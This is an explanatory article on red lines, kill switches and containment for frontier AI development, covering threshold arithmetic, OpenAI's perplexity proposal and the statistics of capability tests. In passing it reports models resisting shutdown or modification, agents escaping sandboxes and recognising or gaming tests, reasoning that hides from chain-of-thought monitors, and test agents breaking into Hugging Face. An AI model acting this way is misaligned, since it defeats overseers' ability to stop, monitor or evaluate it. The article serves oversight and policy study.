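# Red lines and kill switches for dangerous AI capabilities during development

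## What are red lines, kill switches and containment?

In AI safety, a red line is a limit, fixed in advance, that obliges a developer or government to act when an AI system reaches it. A kill switch is any mechanism that lets people, or an automatic system, stop an AI system quickly, wholly or in part. Containment is the set of technical barriers that limit what an AI system can reach. Researchers and governments have proposed these measures to guard against a small class of very severe harms: AI-assisted development of biological weapons, damaging cyberattacks carried out by AI, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it.

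The measures apply to products that the public can use, and also earlier, while a company is still training a model, testing it or using it in-house. A model gains its abilities during training, and public release may come much later or never.

### Origins of the idea

The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) spoke of keeping machines "in a subservient position, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments" in his BBC lecture *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He was discussing why people dislike the thought of a thinking machine and did not ask whether the method would work. He said people would feel humbled even if it did.

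An early international list of red lines came out of a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. They proposed five red lines, including one against systems that copy themselves without human approval. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day.

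Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, reported this for Fortune and noted that the agreement had no legal force and defined no specific thresholds. The headline was wrong to call it a kill switch, because the companies had promised to set and respect red lines, and the text contains no mechanism for stopping a running system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier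 safety framework, a document describing how a company plans to manage such risks as its models improve. Proposals to require literal kill switches, meaning a way to rapidly interrupt an AI system's operation, reached American lawmakers in 2026.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the level of the most advanced ones in existence. Developing one starts with pretraining, in which a company runs an enormous quantity of text, computer code and images through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network until it predicts the data well. These learned numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. The computing job that produces the weights is called a training run. It can last for months, so engineers save a copy of the weights at intervals. Each saved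 copy, called a checkpoint, is itself a working model.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts its weights towards behaviour that scored well. Much RL now trains agents, which are models that use tools to act over many steps, for example by writing and running programs, searching through files or operating a browser. Agents practise in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with restricted access to everything outside it.

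Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. This makes red lines harder to draw, because a model that fell well short of a dangerous ability at the end of pretraining may have it after reinforcement learning, and the same weights may do more with more computing time. A single inspection at the end of one stage is therefore not enough.

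Testing runs alongside the other stages. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that developers typically plan evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. In internal deployment, which happens after or during testing, the company's own staff use the model, for instance to write code or run experiments. Public release is the final stage.

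Harm can occur at several points before it:

- From the first useful checkpoint onwards, a thief or a disloyal employee can copy the weights. This is why the Seoul commitments cover security for unreleased models.
- During RL, an agent takes real actions on real computers. If the sandbox has a gap, some of those actions land outside it.
- During testing, evaluators deliberately try to bring out everything a model can do, an effort called elicitation. To measure skill at hacking they must give the model tools and targets, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents in such a test broke into the AI company Hugging Face.
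- During internal deployment, a model may work on the company's own systems with much the same permissions as an employee, and the safeguards that the company is preparing for outside customers may not yet be in place.

Outsiders usually learn little about these stages while they are happening. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what a company could disclose, publicly or to trusted partners, before a large training run: the run's expected dates, computing power and capability level, whether that level is near a risk threshold, and how the company will monitor the model during training. The monitoring plan matters because a model can cross a red line mid-run, when no release decision is pending and no outside tester has seen it.

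### How the three depend on one another

The term "red line" has a strict sense and a looser one. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* uses the strict sense, in which red lines are non-negotiable prohibitions. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, used the looser sense when she welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). She described red lines as the points at which AI development would become unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". In this sense, a developer may cross a red line once the right safeguards are in place. Most company thresholds are conditional in this way. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability that requires stated safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm, from which a developer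 can derive capability thresholds.

Kill switches also vary. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term for everything from blocking a single internet address to disconnecting an entire data centre. Each switch's owner is the party with technical control over it, which may not be the company that built the model.

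Suppose that a company has announced that it will halt any model able to break into well-defended networks unaided. If its engineers have no quick way to halt all running copies, the announcement changes nothing about the model. Now suppose the reverse, a company with an excellent switch and no agreed line. Its managers have to settle whether to use the switch during the emergency itself, when the cost of stopping is plain and the danger is still in dispute. They may well wait too long. And a company with both still needs time, because somebody has to notice the problem, decide and carry out the stop. The stop prevents the harm only if

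time to detect + time to decide + time to shut down < time until serious harm.

A red line shortens the time needed to decide on a shutdown, because people have already argued the matter out. A kill switch that engineers have built and rehearsed makes the shutdown itself faster. Containment lengthens the time an agent needs to do harm. For example, an agent that cannot reach the internet needs longer to do damage there, if it can do any at all. If a barrier fails unnoticed, the agent can do harm sooner and developers take longer to detect the problem. Developers therefore try not to rely on one barrier. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management, describes defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage.

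### The chemical plant comparison

Chemical engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and Feldgoise and colleagues draw the comparison. A chemical plant's emergency shutdown is a safety instrumented system. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017), following the international standard, divides such a system into sensors, logic solvers and final elements. The sensor takes a reading, the logic solver applies a decision rule to it, and the final element, often a valve, takes the physical action. In an example from IBM's *Safety instrumented system*, a chemical reactor's sensors detect dangerous levels and the shutdown valves automatically stop more material from flowing in.

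*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains when such a device can be trusted. Engineers base the trigger point on the plant's safe operating limits and leave a margin. The device should not normally reset itself after firing, and it has to be independent enough of the ordinary control system that one fault does not disable both. HSE is also wary of relying on people. It assumes that, in a well-designed system, an operator who has to step in will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best.

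In AI development, the sensor is a capability test or a monitoring program, the trigger point is the red line, the decision rule is the written policy (or the official who applies it), and the valve is the kill switch. Containment corresponds to the bund, the wall built around a storage tank to hold spills.

The comparison with a reactor is limited because a model can be copied. A reactor stays in one place, with its valve on the pipe that feeds it, while model weights are a file that can be on many machines at once. Shutting down one data centre doesn't affect a copy in another, or one that a thief took last month. Even when engineers halt a training run cleanly, the latest checkpoint is still in storage, with whatever abilities the model had gained by then. Once a model's weights have spread, there may be no safe state to return to, as there is for a plant. Feldgoise and colleagues note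 that if an agent has escaped its contained environment without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may require using several broad switches together, which takes more coordination.

It fails again because an AI agent can act on the equipment meant to stop it. HSE wants a shutdown system to survive power failure, lightning, corrosive air and even rodents, but none of these adapts to the design of the valve. An agent could act against the switch if a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* reports that models have already resisted shutdown or modification. An agent can also affect the sensor. Fitting a gauge to a vessel doesn't change the pressure inside, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use. Independence therefore has to be stricter for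 AI than for a plant. The model must have no means of reaching the switch, and ideally no means of influencing the reading that triggers it.

### Lines on use, behaviour and capability

Writers on red lines often run together three kinds of limit. Hacking can illustrate all of them.

| What the line limits | Example | What counts as crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| What people may do with AI | Nobody may use an AI system to break into other people's computers | A person's conduct |
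| How a system behaves | An AI system must not break into computers, whatever its user has asked for | An action by the system |
| What a system is able to do | No AI system should be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack by itself | A level of skill, before any attack |

Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council distinguish between use and behaviour in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They observe that governments would typically enforce limits on use by punishing people afterwards, while limits on behaviour can also be design requirements that a system must meet beforehand. They don't treat capability as a separate category, but it appears in the Beijing statement, where some red lines forbid a system to *do* something and others forbid it to be *able* to.

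The wording of a red line matters because a system that refuses to do something may still be able to do it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* asks for systems that are "unable" by design to conduct public surveillance, and compares this to a system that refuses all requests for help with biological weapons. Such a refusal depends on training that a clever prompt can sometimes get around, and that someone who has stolen the weights can try to undo. Ability can also depend on more than the weights. Whether a model can copy itself to another computer depends on both its skill and whether its sandbox has a connection to that computer, so the same model may be on either side of a red line depending on how well its developer has contained it.

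During development, the red line on capability matters most. Rules on use restrict little when the only users are the developer's own staff. Rules on behaviour apply in full, but a violation shows up only when the system commits it, which is too late for the worst harms. According to the same article, developers probably cannot prove beforehand that many current language models will never misbehave. Showing that a model lacks the skill for a particular attack is a more modest task, and it gives more assurance, since a model without the skill will fail at the attack whatever its instructions and whoever holds the weights. Evaluators can also test a checkpoint for the skill while the training run continues, so the developer can respond before any harm occurs. Governments have moved in this direction too. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations undertook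 to work out when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without appropriate safeguards.

A red line on capability also has drawbacks. The skill of finding security holes in a network also helps the network's owner fix them, so banning it outright would prevent much useful work. Developers therefore tend to require safeguards when a model crosses the line, rather than prohibit the capability. Safety then depends again on how the model behaves and on what contains it. The line also works only if tests can detect the capability. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment, because models have become better at recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them.

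## Where should a red line be drawn?

A red line needs something to measure, which could be a system's skill in a test, the computing power used to train it, or its estimated risk of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these three options. A developer or government can also base a red line on behaviour and act on what a system has already done.

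| Quantity | What it measures | When the warning comes | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations in the training run | Before the run starts | Train a small model on a large one's output, or let the model compute more at the time of use |
| Measured capability | Success at a dangerous task under test | During the run, at any checkpoint | Test with poor tools or little effort |
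| Estimated risk | Probability and size of harm | Once analysts have test results and a view of who might misuse the model | Choose favourable assumptions |
| Observed behaviour | What the system has done | After the act | Keep few logs, or look at few of them |

Training compute is the easiest of these to know, because a company has to plan its chips and electricity well ahead and can report the figure in advance. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained on more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk and puts stricter duties on their providers. But compute is a poor guide to danger, because engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI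 限速”倡议*. A red line at 10^26 would not have covered most of these models, whatever their capabilities. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look.

A capability test measures what a model can do, so a more efficient training method doesn't help a model get past it. But the test doesn't account for the setting in which the model is used. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking. One company lets twenty vetted engineers use its model, and the other is about to sell its model to the public. Both models are on the same side of any capability line, though the second is much more dangerous.

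A risk estimate would separate the two because it accounts for who can use a model and what safeguards they would have to defeat. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider risk the ideal basis for a red line in theory, but they write that the estimates are still highly unreliable in practice. Analysts can only assign probabilities to paths to harm they have thought of, so they will give a reassuringly low estimate for a model that could do damage in an unforeseen way.

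A red line based on observed behaviour requires no forecast, but the evidence can come too late, as it did when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. A clean record is also misleading when a model can break into a network but has not yet had occasion to.

Compute, capability and risk estimates work best together. Compute can determine which models to test, and capability can determine which safeguards a model needs. An estimate of risk can determine where to set the capability threshold.

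### From a tolerated risk to a capability threshold

A risk threshold has a simple formal version:

P(harm of size S or more) ≤ δ

Here S is a severity, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, and δ is the highest probability, over a stated period, that a regulator or company will accept. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable.

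Some of the harms in question could happen without AI, so for an AI model it makes sense to limit the *increase* in probability:

P(harm of size S or more, with the model) − P(the same harm, without the model) ≤ δ

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies use such a formula to set capability thresholds, rather than to decide directly whether to release a model. A company first sets a limit on the risk it will tolerate. It then builds a risk model, which maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to the harm. It uses this to work out what level of ability would push the risk over the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company must apply those safeguards to any model that reaches it. After that, the company mainly has to test for the ability, which is easier than estimating the risk afresh for each decision.

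An example shows the arithmetic. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a government will let a model add at most one percentage point to the yearly probability of a cyberattack that costs $1 billion or more, so S is $1 billion and δ is 0.01. Analysts believe that 200 criminal groups would attempt such an attack, and that each makes one attempt every two years. That gives 100 attempts a year. Without the model, an attempt succeeds one time in 10,000. If the attempts are independent of one another, the yearly probability of at least one success is

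1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%.

With the model, the probability is allowed to rise to about 2%. By the same equation, that corresponds to a success rate of just over two in 10,000 per attempt. The model therefore crosses the red line if it more than doubles the attackers' chance of success on each attempt.

Evaluators cannot directly measure a success rate of one in 10,000, because they would have to run tens of thousands of attacks, but they can test each stage of an attack separately. Suppose an attack has four stages, such as getting into the network and staying unnoticed there, and the attacker must succeed at each. The overall success rate is the product of the four separate rates, so a model that raises each one by only 19% doubles it (1.19⁴ ≈ 2). To measure the improvement, evaluators can give one group of testers the model and another group ordinary tools, then compare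 how often each group completes a stage. An average improvement of about a fifth per stage would be enough to reach the threshold, even though the results for any single stage might well look harmless.

A developer can use the same arithmetic to set safeguards. If filters and account checks reliably stop 80% of attempts from getting any help from the model, the model could multiply the success rate of the remaining 20% by about six before the average success rate doubled. The developer could therefore require these safeguards once the model's help more than doubles an attempt's chance of success, and treat them as insufficient once it multiplies that chance by more than six.

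The weakness of the method shows when one of the guesses changes. Nobody has good data on how often an attack of this size would succeed without AI. If the analysts' figure is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the threshold moves a long way:

| Success rate per attempt without the model (invented) | Yearly probability without the model | Yearly probability allowed with it | Largest permitted increase in the success rate |
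|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 10.5% | 1.1 times |

The number of attempts matters as much as the chance that each one succeeds. If the model leads criminals to try twice as often, the extra attempts alone use up nearly the whole allowance, even if each is no more likely to succeed than before.

A company that wanted to release its model could thus reach almost any answer by adjusting a number that nobody can check. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may reward artificially low estimates, which is one reason they want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without settling them. The calculation is still worth doing because it makes the assumptions visible. A critic who thinks there are 2,000 criminal groups can say so and show how the threshold moves, but would have much less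 to dispute if the company announced a capability threshold without showing a calculation.

Someone has to choose δ, because it can't be calculated. This requires weighing a model's possible harms against its benefits, and deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. Koessler and colleagues regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to make that choice, and encourage companies to experiment in the meantime.

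### The Beijing red lines and Karnofsky's tripwires

The signatories of the Beijing statement of March 2024 did no such calculation. They named five things that should not happen:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. This covers building new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
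- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

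*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, covers much of the same ground as the Beijing lines. Those lines are prohibitions, whereas Karnofsky's tripwires are abilities that would make strong and possibly expensive safeguards necessary if an AI had them. They include guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, and helping a state of moderate means build far worse ones. Other tripwires are finding new security holes much faster, making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

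A line is precise if two honest assessors with the same evidence would agree on whether a model has crossed it. Westover and Sheffield (2026) apply a similar test in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable, so they need to define which work counts. They argue that reasonable experts should largely agree on how the definition classifies a piece of work, and that the definition should still hold up when companies relabel their work to escape it.

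The Beijing line on cyberattacks does only moderately well on this test. Suppose a human tester chooses a copy of a hospital's network as the target, and an agent breaks in and locks the files. Along the way, the tester once tells the agent to try a different password list. One assessor says the agent carried out the attack on its own because it did all the technical work, while another says it didn't because a person corrected its course. They may also disagree about whether losses are "serious", since a sum that would close a small clinic is trivial for a bank. And because the statement gives no success rate, they may disagree about whether an agent that succeeds once in fifty attempts is "able" or just lucky. Drafters could fix most of this by specifying, for instance, that people may name the target but give no further help, that the simulated damage must exceed $10 million, and that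 the agent must succeed in at least one attempt in ten. Two assessors would then usually agree, although the figures would be somewhat arbitrary.

Karnofsky's tripwire on AI research is harder to fix, because an assessor can't say that AI has dramatically accelerated research without knowing how fast the research would have gone without it. For example, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its progress in pretraining had accelerated steeply that year and that AI had made a meaningful contribution to the design of its latest models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The company attributed the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. An assessor who accepts that explanation would say that the company hasn't reached the tripwire, but another who gives AI more of the credit might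 conclude that it has. Measuring the acceleration more accurately wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about its cause. A fairer test would have similar research teams work with and without the model for some months, but few companies would want to slow half their staff for that long.

Drafters can also make a line easier to apply by making it wider. Westover and Sheffield point out that a rule counting *all* work at AI companies as capabilities work would be simple and hard to evade. They stop short of this because they want companies to be free to use their remaining computing power on safety, and outsiders to keep some access to the models. But they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. The equivalent for a red line would be to draw it somewhat early and accept some unnecessary stops.

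### The perplexity proposal

Each of the lines above names a danger in advance, so none gives warning of an ability nobody has thought to test for. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a line that doesn't depend on naming the danger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He also proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

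A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. If a model gives the correct tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. It has done as well on average as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same thing as cross-entropy loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces.

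According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company reported that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. At about 0.76, a model began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, does not know what they will be, and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

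The best argument for using perplexity is that it can alert a developer that a model may have surprising abilities, even when every test for a named danger comes back negative. This depends on Pachocki being right, as he believes, that such abilities mainly emerge as models get better at prediction. Perplexity is also a better measure than compute because it falls when engineers find a more efficient method, as well as when they buy more chips. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

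On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a more general policy in *People must remain in control of the future*, which sets out two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should go beyond each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman want to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. They want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably an observer can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

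Much of the proposal is still unspecified. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki gave no first limit and no date. He mentioned a possible milestone, a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). But according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters observed that the proposal doesn't specify what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

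Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, partly because it is an average per token and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one company's software splits the page into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the models' log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. A limit at 0.9 would stop the first company and let the second continue. Mowshowitz is concerned that even OpenAI's own series may not correct for the change in how it split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

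Averaging over characters would remove that problem, but the results would still depend on the choice of text. A model trained on a company's older code will tend to predict that company's newer code better than an equally able model from elsewhere. Comparing models from different developers would require testing them all on the same text, which every developer would have to keep out of its training data. The Greek news site Infocom reports that outsiders cannot currently verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code.

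A second weakness is that perplexity does not capture what a model gains from reasoning. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. In a list of weaknesses reprinted in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have nearly the same perplexity.

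Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but finds drawbacks in it as the basis for a limit. IT之家 reports his comparison of OpenAI's values with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks:

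| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Loss also didn't track capability across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which had almost identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

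Kaplan also argues that such a limit could make development less safe. A company barred from improving its pretraining can still do more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automated tests find less misaligned behaviour in models with larger pretrained networks. Kaplan cautions that the models have also become more aware of being tested, which makes that result harder to interpret.

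Perplexity may track one danger rather well, which is the loss of chain-of-thought monitorability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read. Kaplan accepts that more capable pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally. Altman and Brockman's choice of monitorability for the first threshold therefore makes some sense, because perplexity bears directly on whether chain-of-thought monitoring works. Perplexity is less closely linked to the danger of cyberattacks, because a model's skill at them depends so much on reinforcement learning.

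Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks taken after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki and Altman don't propose to rely on perplexity alone either, so they disagree with him largely about how much weight to give it. Given the evidence in the table, perplexity alone should not be enough to clear a model, but an unexpected drop could still require a developer to stop and test more widely.

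### Bright lines and graded lines

The signatories in Beijing drew bright lines between what is permitted and what is forbidden, while Altman and Brockman propose a series of thresholds, each with new requirements.

A bright line saves time in an emergency. It also guards against motivated reasoning, in which people who want to proceed persuade themselves that the risk is acceptable, a point Koessler and colleagues make about risk thresholds. And a simple promise makes it easier for outsiders to see whether a company has kept it.

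The usual objection to a bright line is that danger rises gradually. If the line were set at doubling attackers' success, a model that multiplied it by 1.9 would be permitted and one that multiplied it by 2.1 would be forbidden, though no test could reliably tell the two apart. A single hard limit also gives developers a strong reason to aim just below it, or to test less thoroughly when a model comes close. Defenders of bright lines can accept these points and reply that a speed limit prevents accidents even though its exact value is arbitrary within a few miles an hour. Drafters can also leave a safety margin below the dangerous level, as chemical engineers do.

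With graded lines, the burden on the developer grows with the evidence. The developer can respond to a modest result with a modest measure, such as closer monitoring, and keep the option of a full stop for later. Each step is less burdensome, so developers are less tempted to hide a result. They can also revise the later steps as they learn, whereas a fixed rule from 2024 could lock in safeguards that soon look crude.

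But a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody decided to accept. At each threshold, the company has already invested in the next model, which looks only slightly riskier than the last. OpenAI's version is open to this objection because its limits are meant to rise as confidence in safety techniques grows, and the company most confident in its own techniques may be the one that gains from raising the limits. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement, but it could reply that industry-wide thresholds would leave less of that judgement to any one company.

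One weakness Pachocki mentions is that perplexity is hard to use in a graded scheme. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Evenly spaced thresholds would therefore allow increasingly large jumps in ability. To prevent this, the thresholds would have to get closer together at a rate that nobody can yet calculate.

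British nuclear regulation combines fixed limits with graded duties. A plant is unacceptable if its yearly risk of death is above one in 10,000, and the risk is broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Operators must reduce any risk between those limits as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI developer could similarly strengthen its safeguards as a model's abilities grow, and stop development at a fixed level of ability regardless of the safeguards in place. That level would have to be well below the dangerous one, by at least the tests' margin of error.

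## Can tests show that a line has been crossed?

A capability threshold is useful only if somebody can tell which side of it a model is on. Developers and outside testers try to find out with dangerous-capability evaluations, which are tests that estimate how far a model could cause or assist a particular severe harm. These tests are better at showing that a model has crossed a line than at showing that it hasn't. A model that takes over a realistic copy of a company's network has some skill at hacking. Failure could mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers gave it too little time, too few attempts or the wrong task.

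### How an evaluation works

An evaluation has six steps:

1. Evaluators write a threat model, which is a plausible route from a model's abilities to a severe harm. METR found that company policies most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group reviews and approves the threat models.
2. They choose proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for parts of that route. For cyberattacks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. A human would need about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.
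3. They try to elicit everything the model can do, by giving it good tools, clear instructions and plenty of computing time, and by switching off filters that would block its answers.
4. They score the attempts, for instance by counting how many of the 32 steps the model completed.
5. They compare the scores with the threshold. This takes interpretation, because companies usually write thresholds in words. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, and no test measures that directly.
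6. Named people weigh the scores together with other evidence and decide whether the model is over the line.

METR relied on more than a test result when it judged the risk of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time, and estimated it at between 75 and 350 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors partly because of this estimate and partly because it had found no risky change in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools.

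### What ten attempts can show

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over all of The Last Ones. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Three successes in ten attempts give an estimated success rate of 30%, but luck plays a large part in so few attempts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in only about one in forty sets of ten attempts. A model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely.

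A run of failures is just as hard to interpret. If the true success rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred failures in a hundred attempts are therefore consistent with a true success rate as high as 3%, and evaluators need 300 failures in 300 attempts to lower that limit to 1%. For ten attempts, the approximation gives 30%, slightly above the exact figure of 26%.

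Suppose a red line forbids any agent that can take over such a network in at least one attempt in ten. In a test of ten attempts, an agent exactly on the line would have about a 35% chance of failing every one, so ten failures would be weak evidence of safety. Three successes would fall just short of the usual statistical standard for proving a crossing, since such an agent would have about a 7% chance of succeeding at least three times.

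AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which took over the network in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. On these numbers alone, the improvement could be chance. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least this wide in either direction would appear about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. The research group Epoch AI attributes a public disagreement about the model's hacking skill to this difference between versions, because some people had tested an early one that was much weaker. A developer therefore can't assume that a test result for one checkpoint holds for the next.

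More attempts would narrow the interval. About 320 would be enough to estimate a rate near 30% to within five percentage points. But the interval accounts only for chance variation on one network. To learn how the model would do on other networks, evaluators have to build them and test it there.

### Small budgets and easy tests

A model can also fail because the testers stopped it too soon. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use in each attempt to keep tests affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular raised those caps and found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage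 points to the success rate.

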